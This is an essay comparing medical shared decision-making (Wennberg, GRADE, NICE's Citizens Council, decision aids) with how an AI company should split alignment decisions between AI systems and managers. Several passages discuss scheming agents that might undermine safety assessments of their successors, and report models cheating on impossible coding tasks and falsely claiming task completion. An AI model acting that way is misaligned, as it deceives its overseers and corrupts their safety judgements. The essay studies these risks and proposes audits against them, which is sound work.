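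Relatives may think they have their own claim to decide. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 supported using predictors. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Patients may care less about their relatives having a say. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

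People who can choose but would rather not, however, can give their authority to someone else. A patient who tells her doctor to decide has made a decision about her care, and the doctor may then act on his best guess about her values. But she may care how he guesses. She might be happy for him to ask her sister, but not for a computer to search her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would therefore make predictors voluntary wherever possible, and let people say which information a predictor may use and how much weight it should have. This means asking people once how they want others to decide for them, instead of asking about every treatment.

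Unlike an unconscious patient, an AI company's managers can usually answer questions, so a system's ability to predict their answers doesn't give it the authority to act on those predictions. But the managers could delegate a class of decisions to the system, as some patients do with their doctors, and keep the right to overrule it.

The people who will use the model are more like the unconscious patient, because the company can't ask all of them about every recipe. Its staff have to guess for them, and relatives' record of guessing for patients suggests that staff shouldn't be too confident. A predictor built from surveys of users might do at least as well. The company could also check the predictor by showing a fresh sample of users the two recipes and asking which they prefer, which doctors can't do with an unconscious patient.

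## The case that alignment lacks the conditions medicine relies on

Alignment research may be too different from medicine for Wennberg's categories to work there, even if they work well for patients. A doctor who leaves a preference-sensitive choice to a patient usually relies on four conditions:

1. Trials have shown what each treatment does.
2. The person who chooses will live with the result.
3. Many patients face the same choice, so doctors can learn from earlier mistakes.
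4. The adviser is not the thing under examination, and has no large stake in the answer.

Alignment research meets these conditions only in part, and for some of its most important questions it may meet none of them.

### Proof of what works

Trials have shown that beta blockers help heart attack patients. Researchers can't run a comparable trial to find out whether a powerful AI system would turn against them, because they would have to give it the chance to do serious harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could therefore go badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research never try to sabotage it.

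They imagine a series of agents, each more capable than the last. At every stage, human researchers and the current agent study how to align the next one, then produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the new agent starts work and helps to assess its successor.

Some of the tasks behind this estimate are crisp, meaning experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, researchers have to judge how much a test of honesty reveals about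 an agent's behaviour when the stakes are real, and combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared flaw can weaken the evidence from several studies. Suppose researchers initially put the chance that a new agent is scheming at 50%. They run ten studies, each of which would expose a scheming agent half the time, and find nothing. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten once in 1,024 attempts, so the probability that this agent isn't scheming rises to 99.9%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption and so could not expose a scheming agent. A scheming agent would then pass all ten about 10% of the time, and the probability that this one isn't scheming would be only 91%.

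People who require a probability above 95% should release the agent at 99.9% and hold it back at 91%. Even if they are perfectly clear about their values, they could make the wrong decision because the researchers overlooked the assumption the studies shared.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems' mistakes may be harder for people to catch. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can write more papers than anyone has time to read carefully.

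The evidence from current models is suggestive. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. But people caught these failures, so they don't show that reviewers will miss subtler ones. No experiment has yet shown that a whole research programme would produce a misleading safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem by testing whether AI assistance helps non-experts reach the right answer on tasks that only experts can judge unaided.

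If they are right, many alignment questions are neither preference-sensitive nor like effective care. Whether an agent is scheming, for example, is a question of fact rather than preference, but nobody has proved the answer. Referring it to managers as a matter of preference would be asking them to vote on a fact. Their vote could be wrong, just as the heart patients were wrong to expect an opened artery to prevent a heart attack.

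Managers can still decide how much risk they are willing to accept. The system should therefore ask them about that separately and give its estimate with the assumptions behind it, though this helps only if the estimate is roughly right.

Testing whatever the agents produce doesn't fully solve the problem. *Automation collapse*, a post on an alignment forum, considers a plan in which an AI system invents training methods and people accept a method if the resulting models pass certain tests. People would still need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would fail those tests. Unless they rely on the AI system's own arguments, they have to supply that reason themselves, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the case for a method that humans wrote. The post recommends looking for a set-up that is easier to analyse because people define more of the structure and the agent has less freedom. On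 this view, people should keep the decision about what counts as enough evidence, for a reason that has little to do with anyone's preferences.

### Work that expands to fill capacity

Supply-sensitive care may be a closer match for these unproven questions. *Supply-Sensitive Care*, a 2007 briefing from Wennberg's Dartmouth Atlas Project, begins with the researcher Milton Roemer's observation in the early 1960s that hospital beds, once built, get used. Across 306 American regions, the supply of beds was associated with 54% of the variation in hospital admission rates for conditions that didn't need surgery. For hip fractures, which nearly always need hospital care, the figure was 6%.

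Among patients in the last six months of life, the average time in hospital ranged from about six to twenty days. Regions with sicker people might build more beds, but the Dartmouth Atlas Project considers it very unlikely that differences in illness explain much of this variation. The project also searched a British handbook of the best medical evidence for advice on when to admit or next see patients with cancer, chronic lung disease or heart failure, and found none. Doctors assumed that more care was better and used the capacity they had.

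No textbook specifies how much testing an AI system needs before release. The amount may depend on how many agents and computers a company has and how soon it wants to launch. No theory of alignment determined how many agents Anthropic used in its August study, or how long they worked.

This is only an analogy, because nobody has compared AI companies as the Dartmouth group compared hospitals. It is also imperfect, because an unnecessary hospital stay can harm a patient, while an extra test usually provides at least a little information. But extra tests that share a flaw can add a lot of confidence and very little information, as the ten studies did.

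The analogy is most useful for the remedy it suggests. Wennberg's group wanted hospitals to answer for their capacity, and didn't expect patients to decide how many beds a region should have. The group also complained that hardly anyone had studied whether patients who got more hospital care did better. Alignment researchers could similarly study which tests predict how a model later behaves before using cheap AI labour to run many more of them.

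Defenders of the medical model can reply that weak evidence doesn't always prevent a patient from choosing. Wennberg wanted men with early prostate cancer to decide despite the shortage of trials, because doctors could tell them roughly what was at stake and admit what they didn't know. Defenders can also cite supply-sensitive care to show that medicine often lacks proof too, but this reply is weaker. Wennberg had to put such care in a separate category, which partly supports the objection.

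The medical model therefore still works under ordinary uncertainty, but it fails when the adviser can't say how uncertain the estimate is, because the people choosing then have nothing reliable to weigh. This danger seems real for overall safety assessments and much smaller for the choice between recipes A and B, where anyone can count the refusals.

### One person who lives with the result

A patient bears most of the consequences of her own choice, but a company chooses recipe A or B for everyone who uses its chatbot, and for some people who don't. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can call a system aligned without saying "for whom, and at what cost". The more people a system has to serve, the fewer values they all share, and the values that remain, such as justice, are too vague to train a model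 on.

LaCroix expects this problem to grow as models take on more kinds of tasks and reach more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its goal was precise and few people had a direct interest in it. A general-purpose chatbot has neither advantage. The most serious conflicts arise when a system affects people who neither build it nor profit from it.

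Medicine also has choices like this. One person's refusal of a vaccine can expose others to disease. A screening programme has to set one starting age and one cut-off for everybody it invites, although some would rather risk a missed cancer than a false alarm. A health service with a fixed budget can't spend the same money on two patients. *Patient and public involvement* argues for consulting ordinary members of the public on policies that trade off competing interests, because doctors, companies and patient groups all have a stake in them, while people without a strong interest can act more like a jury.

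England has tried this. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. It measures benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health, and normally recommends a treatment if it costs no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. To help decide when other considerations should count, NICE set up a Citizens Council of people broadly representative of the adult population. According to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), a presentation from a network that advises governments on health spending, the topics usually came from NICE's expert committees, which ran into value judgements while drafting guidance. The committees escalated these questions to the Council much as an AI might escalate them to humans.

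In January 2006 the Council spent three days on the *rule of rescue*, the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger whatever it costs. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) records that 21 of the 27 members wanted NICE to allow for it in exceptional cases. The other six said that the health service has duties to groups as well as individuals, and no duty to save life at any cost. The majority listed questions for NICE to ask, including whether the patient would otherwise die at once, whether the treatment was likely to extend life, and whether it was prohibitively expensive.

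Two years later NICE decided against the rule because money spent on a rescue might deny other people the care they need, as The Independent reported in *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*. A NICE director added that existing guidance already allowed for exceptional cases. The chairman of the British Medical Association's ethics committee objected that the rule gave doctors some useful flexibility in extreme cases.

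NICE's later policies moved some way towards the Council's view. *NICE and Fair?*, a history of its methods, describes public and political protest after NICE rejected several cancer drugs in 2008. In 2009 NICE raised the limit to £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extend the lives of dying patients. It later set a limit of £100,000 for drugs for very rare diseases, rising to £300,000 for those with the largest benefits.

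Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, found that NICE had recommended all 13 rare-disease drugs it had assessed under this programme. At these prices, other patients probably lose between 6 and 60 QALYs for each one gained. NICE still maintained that it could not apply the rule of rescue. Charlton argues that NICE acted in accordance with the rule, though probably not because of it, and never fully explained its reasons. What NICE eventually did therefore resembles the Council's advice, but there is little sign that the advice caused it.

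NICE sometimes consulted the Council too late to matter. It used to count health benefits for 3.5% less with each year's delay, so a year of good health fifty years from now counted for less than a fifth of a year today. This seemingly technical rate helped push a drug for a childhood bone cancer over the cost limit. After public criticism in 2011, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5% in special cases, which makes the same future year count for nearly half. It asked the Council about the change several months after making it.

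The Council's members also did not always agree. In 2008 they voted 24 to 2 that NICE should take the severity of a disease into account, but Watts, in *Report on NICE Citizens Council meeting inequalities in health*, records a split of 15 to 10, with one member undecided, over how far to favour the most disadvantaged. NICE's board made the final decision. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that the Council had met after 2015, although NICE has since held other discussions with the public. Murray and Shah (2025), in *Focusing On What Matters Most*, describe workshops in 2023 at which 55 people considered which topics NICE should examine first.

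The medical model can still apply without a single patient, though the lack of one changes who should decide. The choice between recipes A and B still depends on values, and a panel of users could hear the evidence and vote. NICE's experience suggests that a company should consult such a panel before committing to a choice, and explain publicly if it rejects the advice. A panel can't tailor its choice to each person as a doctor can, so a company should let users choose their own settings where this wouldn't harm anyone else, and use the panel for choices that have to be the same for everybody.

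### Many patients to learn from

A surgeon whose operation kills one patient in ten will almost certainly know that something is wrong after a hundred operations. If each release of a powerful AI system carried a 10% chance of disaster, ten releases in a row would still go well about 35% of the time, so that record would be poor evidence of safety. A large enough disaster might also leave no chance to apply its lessons to a later release.

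Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists often make bad judgments and recover from them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. The correction took decades, but the mistake did little harm in the meantime. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

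Independent checks could partly make up for the lack of repetition. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for them in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie coded all ten papers alone. The true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, but even that would be low for a field whose mistakes may be irreversible.

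Medicine has irreversible choices too. A woman can't undo the removal of a breast, though doctors can learn from her experience before they advise the next patient. Very rare diseases are a closer parallel, because there may be very few later patients to benefit from what doctors learn. The maker of one drug in Charlton's review expected to treat one person a year in England. NICE agreed to pay for several of these drugs while the company collected more data. This shows that institutions can act on limited evidence and keep learning, but not that they choose well. One person interviewed for *NICE and Fair?* said that committees now had to decide on "much much worse evidence" than in the past.

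Many alignment choices allow the same approach. A company could use recipe A for a month, count the complaints and switch to recipe B if there were too many. This doesn't work when the first serious failure might be permanent, or when a system could hide its faults while people were watching. People then need proof in advance, so the lack of repetition matters mainly because it makes the lack of proof more dangerous. It also gives an AI system a reason to refer to humans any choice they couldn't reverse, even if the system thinks the evidence is clear.

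### An adviser with no stake in the answer

A surgeon may earn more if her patient chooses surgery. The patient can take that into account, or ask a doctor who doesn't operate. In automated alignment research, the adviser may be a copy of the system under study or the predecessor that helped build it. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, each agent supplies evidence that the next one is safe, so a mistake about an early agent could affect every later assessment. If the first agent were scheming, it could undermine the research from the start.

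One reply is that an AI system needn't have an interest like the surgeon's in her fee. LaCroix notes that human advisers bring their own interests to the job, whereas an AI system's objectives come from its designers, so a conflict isn't inevitable. But LaCroix also thinks that designers can't specify those objectives completely and correctly, and that an adviser who knows things its client doesn't can serve the client badly even when they want the same result. The surgeon's interest is at least easy to correct for, because everyone knows that her fee gives her a reason to recommend surgery. If an AI system has acquired an unintended goal, people may not know what the goal is or how it affects the system's advice.

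Medicine also accepts advice from parties with an obvious stake. Until 2006, NICE had independent academics review all the evidence on every treatment it assessed. It then introduced a process, mostly for new drugs, in which the manufacturer gathers the evidence and the academics only check its submission. This cut the time from 51 weeks to 43. A process introduced in 2017 relies on the manufacturer even more, and cut the time to 32 weeks for some cheaper treatments. One interviewee called the 2006 change "the start of a slippery slope". AI companies are under similar pressure to move faster, since the main argument for automating alignment research is that human researchers are too slow.

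Under NICE's arrangement, the academics who check a manufacturer's evidence still don't work for the manufacturer. An AI company could easily lose this safeguard. If it asks one copy of a model to review another copy's research, the reviewer has had the same training and will probably miss many of the same errors. A model from a different company would be a better reviewer, though it may have learned from much of the same data.

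The medical model can therefore still work when the adviser has a stake in the choice, as long as someone independent can check the advice. For recipes A and B, an outside team can write new test questions and count the harmful answers. But if nobody can check an agent's claim that its successor is safe, the managers who approve the release are in the same position as the greedy doctor's patient. They can refuse, but everything they know about the choice comes from the adviser.

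## Who sorts the decisions, and how often the sorting is wrong

A rule that leaves preference-sensitive decisions to patients, or to an AI company's managers, works only if somebody can recognise those decisions. In medicine, the panels that write guidelines for doctors have long had to judge whether nearly every patient should have a treatment or whether it depends on the patient. Researchers have checked many of these judgements and found that in a good many, the panels broke the rules they were supposed to follow.

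### How a guideline panel grades a treatment

The main system for rating medical evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Its users judge how certain the evidence is, from high to very low, separately from how strongly to recommend the treatment.

The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* calls a recommendation *strong* if all or almost all informed people would follow it. A *conditional* (or weak) recommendation is one that most would follow but a substantial number would not, so the doctor should make time for shared decision-making. The *Clinical practice guideline on the use of single-operator cholangioscopy* adds that doctors don't need decision aids for strong recommendations but may find them helpful for conditional ones. The two grades therefore correspond roughly to effective care and preference-sensitive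 care.

Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, describes how a panel gets from evidence to a grade:

1. It looks at evidence on what patients value, and chooses the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important.
2. It weighs the benefits against the harms and burdens, taking account of how certain the evidence is, and states the values behind its judgement.
3. It makes a strong recommendation if the good effects clearly outweigh the bad and the certainty is moderate or high. Otherwise the recommendation is nearly always conditional.

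Costs and fairness come second, and matter most for policies that cover a whole population.

According to *The British Society of Gastroenterology/UK-PBC primary biliary cholangitis treatment and management guidelines*, a weak recommendation is also more likely to be right when patients' values vary a lot or the panel doesn't know what they are. In effect, the panel judges whether nearly all patients fall on the same side of the threshold weight. For the blood-clot drug, a panel would probably make a strong recommendation for the first three months and a weak one after that.

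The line between the grades is vague. The transplant guideline says "all or almost all" informed people would follow a strong recommendation, but the British one says only that "most" would. Two panels could agree that 85% of informed patients would want a treatment and still grade it differently.

A recommendation can also be graded conditional because patients' values differ, because the good and bad effects are closely balanced, or because nobody knows what the treatment does. The reason may not matter much to a patient, who has to choose in any case. It matters more in alignment research, where managers can settle a trade-off by choosing but can't settle whether an agent is scheming. An AI system that borrowed GRADE's two grades would need to record why it had called a decision conditional.

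### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE warns panels against strong recommendations when the evidence is weak. If nobody knows what a treatment does, it is hard to be confident that nearly all informed patients would want it. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, list five exceptions:

- The patient's life is in danger and the treatment might help. One panel strongly recommended a toxic drug for a deadly fungal infection on weak evidence that it saves lives.
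- The benefit is uncertain, but the harm is well established.
- Two treatments seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper. Antibiotics for a type of stomach lymphoma are an example, since the alternatives are radiation and removing the stomach.
- Two options definitely work equally well, and one of them might be riskier.
- The benefit is uncertain and the harm could be catastrophic.

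The last exception carries over well to AI research. Weak evidence that a training method could cause a disaster is enough reason for a system to stop using it without asking anyone first.

World Health Organization (WHO) panels often made strong recommendations on weak evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers the guidelines WHO issued from 2007 to 2012. The 43 guidelines that graded both the evidence and the recommendations under the GRADE system contained 289 strong recommendations, 160 of which rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

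Alexander, Brito and colleagues then sorted the 160 by whether the strong grade was justified. Twenty-five met one of the exceptions, 33 had better evidence than the panel had said, and 29 were statements of good practice. The remaining 73, about a quarter of all the strong recommendations, should have been conditional.

Panel members gave their reasons in interviews for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015). Some saw little value in conditional recommendations or worried that people would ignore them. They also mentioned politics, and some felt certain that a treatment worked even though they had rated the evidence as weak. The researchers attributed part of the problem to a limited understanding of GRADE. But a panel member who chooses the strong grade so that people won't ignore the advice seems to understand how the grades differ.

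Other organisations have similar records. Yao and colleagues examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer, and *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined Irish national guidelines.

| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Resting on weak or no evidence | Of these, met an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 289 | 160 (55%) | 25 |
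| American, heart disease, 2013–2021 | 715 | 232 (32%) | 26 |
| American, cancer, 2012–2021 | 531 | 122 (23%) | 40 |
| Irish, 2019–2022 | 151 | 96 (64%) | 55 |

The Irish panels did better on exceptions partly because half of their guidelines dealt with emergencies, where a patient's life is often in danger. (Chong and colleagues didn't assess the 18 recommendations that had no studies behind them.) But the panels didn't state in any of the guidelines which exception they were relying on. Chong and colleagues had to work that out afterwards, and a doctor reading the guideline would have to do the same.

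How a panel reaches a recommendation seems to affect how strong it makes it. The American organisations label some recommendations as expert consensus and others as evidence-based. When the evidence was weak, the heart panels made 58% of their consensus recommendations strong, compared with 38% of the evidence-based ones. Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations, 113 were in favour of an intervention. Experts relying on their own judgement were apparently much more willing to recommend an intervention for everyone than to advise everyone against one.

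These counts overstate the harm in one way, because many of the Irish recommendations that fit none of the exceptions only settled local procedure, such as which organisation was responsible for a task. One of the strong recommendations that Yao and colleagues counted as unjustified was to calculate a patient's risks before a heart valve operation, and few patients would object to that calculation.

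The counts probably understate the problem in another way, because they include a strong recommendation only if the evidence is weak. The evidence on the two breast cancer operations is excellent, but the choice between them still depends on what the woman values, so the counts would miss a strong recommendation for either one. The mistake does happen. *Importance of Decision Quality in Breast Cancer Care* (Sepucha and Belkora, 2010) reports that quality programmes had promoted a higher rate of breast-conserving surgery as a measure of better care. A hospital whose well-informed patients more often chose to have the breast removed would score badly for respecting their wishes.

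These studies show how often panels broke GRADE's rules. None surveyed informed patients on whether they would follow the recommendations, so the studies don't directly show how often panels were wrong about what patients would choose.

### Specialists who recommend their own treatment

Fowler and colleagues surveyed American prostate cancer specialists in 1998 for *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000). They heard from 504 urologists, who perform the surgery, and 559 radiation oncologists. For men with a moderately aggressive tumour that hadn't spread and a life expectancy of more than ten years, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiation were equivalent. For most kinds of tumour, each group was more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other group's.

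Both groups said they gave patients similar estimates of complication risk, so they don't seem to have disagreed much about that part of the evidence. They disagreed to some extent about whether the decision was preference-sensitive. A urologist who preferred surgery might still have let the patient choose, and a questionnaire can't show what happened in the consulting room.

Both groups favoured watchful waiting only for men with less than ten years to live and the mildest cancers. A man who got a second opinion from the other kind of specialist would probably have heard two views on surgery and radiation, but no recommendation for watchful waiting.

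Medical Xpress (2010) quotes researchers who compared the specialists Medicare patients saw with the treatment they got. The pattern suggested to them that specialists' preferences were affecting patients' decisions. Prescrire, a French medical journal, discusses a study by Jang and colleagues of the doctors men visited before treatment. It concludes that a urologist's decision to refer a man to a radiation oncologist depends more on factors such as the urologist's own views and the distance to a radiotherapy centre than on the man's condition. Studies of this kind can't rule out that some men had already decided what they wanted. But they describe the situation an AI company should worry about, in which the adviser who prefers one option also decides whether anyone else reviews the choice.

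### What doctors think patients want

An adviser who misjudges people's values will sort decisions badly. If a doctor believes that nearly every cancer patient values living longer above everything else, she will classify chemotherapy that adds a few months of life as effective care.

Figures in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* suggest that doctors can badly misjudge what patients want. Doctors thought 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They thought 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, but only 59% did. The article also cites a study in which patients valued staying alive with severely declining mental abilities much less than doctors believed.

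The breast cancer figures come from small surveys. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' preferences matter*, credit them to Lee and colleagues' *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), a study designed to choose questions for a questionnaire. On average, 17 patients and 21 healthcare providers answered each of its separate surveys on surgery, breast reconstruction and drug treatment.

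An earlier conference abstract, Lee, Levin and Sepucha (2008), in *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment*, apparently describes the same surveys. It lists 14 providers and 15 patients for surgery and 27 providers and 17 patients for drug treatment. The percentages fit these numbers: 10 of 14 is 71%, 1 of 15 is 7%, 26 of 27 is 96% and 10 of 17 is 59%. If the percentages do come from these samples, the 7% of patients whose top priority was keeping the breast represents one woman.

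A gap as wide as 10 of 14 against 1 of 15 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the two groups probably had different priorities. The size of the gap is much less certain, because one woman in 15 is consistent with a true share of patients as high as about 32%. Participants picked their three most important items, so "top priority" probably means one of the top three.

The two groups may also have been answering slightly different questions. The patients were survivors looking back on a choice they had already made, while the providers were presumably thinking of patients in general. In the drug treatment survey, 87% of patients but 4% of providers said that preserving fertility was not important. This gap may exist only because most of these women were past the age of having children.

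*Measuring decision quality*, a much larger survey, is more reassuring. It had replies from 440 breast cancer patients, and 89% had received surgery that matched their goals. Doctors may be poor at guessing what patients in general want but do reasonably well once they talk to an individual patient. Or some women may have adjusted their goals to fit the operation they had already had. The evidence supports the claim that doctors can be badly wrong about patients' priorities, but it doesn't establish a particular error rate.

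Such mistakes usually go unnoticed, as Susan's needless mastectomy did. Mulley and colleagues point out that doctors seldom face any consequences for misunderstanding their patients, whereas an executive who misunderstands her customers may go bankrupt. Patients may not complain, because they may not know they had another option.

Doctor and patient may even disagree about whether there was a choice. In a 2003 study described in slides from the National Academies, Keating and colleagues asked surgeons and their breast cancer patients whether they had discussed both operations. In 22% of cases, the surgeon said they had discussed both and the patient said they had discussed only one. Some patients had probably forgotten, but a patient who doesn't remember hearing about the other operation can hardly say she would have preferred it.

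### An adviser that sorts its own decisions

An AI system that both does the research and decides what to refer can keep a choice for itself by calling it technical. It can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. The urologists presumably believed that surgery was best, and the WHO's panel members wanted people to follow good advice. A system confident in recipe A might likewise sincerely describe the choice between A and B as a matter of following the evidence.

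Feedback from managers could make this worse. They complain about wasted time when the system refers a trivial choice to them, but they don't notice when it keeps a choice they would have wanted to make. A system that learns from their reactions will therefore learn to refer fewer choices, even if they never asked for that.

Medicine's usual safeguard is a panel. The panel that wrote the *EHS Guidelines on the Management of Primary Ventral and Incisional Hernias* let outside advisers join the discussion but not the judgements. Its members then voted anonymously, and any decision that wasn't unanimous needed a majority of more than 70%. Anonymous voting makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But the WHO used panels too, and members with similar training may overlook the same option, as both groups of prostate specialists may have done with watchful waiting. A panel of copies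 of one model would be especially prone to this.

Disclosing interests is easier, but it does less. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, for example, discloses that Mulley receives fees and royalties for decision aids and that Elwyn founded a group that produces them. This might lead a careful reader to check figures that make decision aids seem badly needed, but it doesn't reveal that one of those figures may rest on 15 patients. According to Sepucha and Belkora, the international standards for decision aids go beyond disclosure and call for an assurance that the developers have no financial stake in any of the options. An AI system could disclose that a choice affects its own successor, but the managers still wouldn't know how far to discount its advice.

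Audits are more promising because they can produce an error rate. Mulley and colleagues' main recommendation is that the National Health Service measure how often doctors misjudge patients' preferences. Sepucha and Belkora describe a questionnaire that could help, which asks a woman what she knows about breast surgery and what matters to her. Her answers show whether she was informed and whether her treatment matched her goals.

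An AI company could similarly take a random sample of the decisions its system didn't refer, and have people sort them again without knowing how the system sorted them. The sample would need to be fairly large. If 1% of the unreferred decisions should have gone to people, a sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. Decisions with large or irreversible effects are probably rare, so the company should check a higher proportion of those.

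An audit can still miss choices that the system never recorded. For example, if a system tests a recipe on 1,000 queries without considering 5,000, its log may contain nothing about that choice for an auditor to sample. To find such choices, auditors should read some of the code and results as well as the log. They also shouldn't rely on the system's own account of what it told the managers, since surgeons' accounts often differed from their patients'. Requiring the system to record, for each choice it kept rather than referred, its reason for concluding that people's values wouldn't change the answer would also help. The Irish panels didn't record their equivalent reasons, so others had to guess at them.

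### A blind sorting test

Researchers could test how well AI advisers sort decisions by giving the same real decisions to people and to models. They might collect 200 choices from automated alignment projects like Anthropic's August study, such as which benchmarks to use, how to combine the scores, and how much mathematical ability a model may lose in exchange for being safer. They would remove any sign of who made each choice and how it turned out. Several models and several panels, including company researchers, outside researchers and ordinary users, would then independently sort each choice into one of three groups: the evidence settles it, it depends on values, or nobody has good enough evidence yet.

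Some evidence suggests that people can apply such rules consistently. Two of Yao and colleagues' reviewers separately judged which strong recommendations met an exception, and their kappa scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.74 for the heart guidelines and 0.81 for the cancer guidelines. But the reviewers worked on the same team and could have made the same mistakes, so the test needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's sorting.

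GRADE's definition of a strong recommendation suggests a way to test the sorting. Where the evidence is good, researchers could explain the options and their effects to a few hundred people the result would affect, and ask each to choose. If nearly all of them choose the same option, an AI system could safely have made that choice itself. If they split, the choice depends on values, however the panels and models classified it.

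Researchers should also describe some choices twice, once in technical language and once in terms of who would be better or worse off, to see whether the wording changes how a model sorts them. They should include choices in which the model might have a stake, such as how strictly to test its successor.

If the panels couldn't predict which choices would split people, there would be little point in asking an AI system to refer preference-sensitive decisions, because nobody could reliably tell it which decisions to refer. If the panels could predict this but the models couldn't, people would have to do the sorting. A model might also match the panels on most choices but classify more choices as technical when they involved its successor. The company could then let the model sort the other choices and send those involving its successor to people from the start.

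## What decision aids achieve in trials

Correctly identifying preference-sensitive decisions is only useful if the people who receive them can choose by their own values. Someone can have all the facts and still not see how they relate to what she cares about. Medical researchers have tested whether decision aids help by giving an aid to some patients and ordinary care to others. The result they most want is a *values-congruent choice*, an informed choice that matches the patient's stated values.

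### How doctors and patients use an aid

The last step in preference diagnosis is a conversation with the patient. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* divides it into three parts, known as the three-talk model. In *team talk*, the doctor explains that there is a choice and invites the patient to work it out with her. *Option talk* covers the benefits and harms of each option, including no treatment where that is feasible. In *decision talk*, the patient chooses or asks for a recommendation, and they go back to the options if his choice seems to conflict with his stated priorities.

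A decision aid gives much of the information a clinician would give in option talk, and the patient can read it at home. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, says in *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* that aids supplement the consultation rather than replace it.

One example is NHS England's 18-page leaflet *Making a decision about enlarged prostate (BPE)* (2023). An enlarged prostate isn't cancer, but it can press on the bladder and wake a man several times a night. The leaflet starts with the option of doing nothing, then covers changes he can make himself (such as giving up caffeine), two main kinds of drug and eight procedures. Of every 100 men who see a doctor about the condition, about 50 manage with changes of their own, 45 choose drugs and 5 choose surgery.

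For men considering surgery, the leaflet gives the effects of each procedure per 100 men. Four of the eight are enough to show the trade-off.

| Procedure | Symptoms improved | Another operation within 5 years | New problems ejaculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TURP (a heated wire cuts tissue away) | 70–90 | 10–15 | 50–80 |
| HoLEP (a laser removes tissue) | 90–95 | 1–5 | 75–85 |
| Rezūm (steam destroys tissue) | 70–90 | about 10 | 0–3 |
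| Urolift (implants hold the prostate open) | 70–90 | 10–15 | less than 1 |

HoLEP is the most likely to relieve the symptoms and the least likely to need repeating, but most men have trouble ejaculating afterwards. Hardly any do after Urolift. If we take the middle of each range, HoLEP causes about eight more ejaculation problems than Urolift for each repeat operation it avoids. That ratio is the threshold weight between the two, leaving symptom relief aside.

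In the leaflet, a man instead marks on three scales how much he cares about erections, how much he cares about ejaculation, and whether he would accept a slower recovery to avoid another operation. He writes down what matters most to him and takes the page to his specialist. A checklist at the end covers whether he knows enough, is clear about which benefits and harms matter most, has enough support and feels sure.

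Even a careful decision aid can mislead. NHS England tells men that their symptoms are unlikely to improve if they do nothing, but a later page shows 60 in 100 improving without an active drug, at least in the first months. This is probably because these men were taking dummy pills in drug trials, and people often feel better on dummy pills. The leaflet also gives a five-year figure for repeat operations after Urolift, but its notes on sources mention only one or two years of Urolift data. A man who used that figure to choose between HoLEP and Urolift would be relying on it too much.

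### The Cochrane review

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement. They compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Trials | Result with an aid | Certainty |
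|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 107 | 11.90 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 25 | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Passive role in the decision | 21 | 0.72 times as likely | High |
| Regret about the decision | 22 | No difference | High |
| Values-congruent choice | 21 | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |

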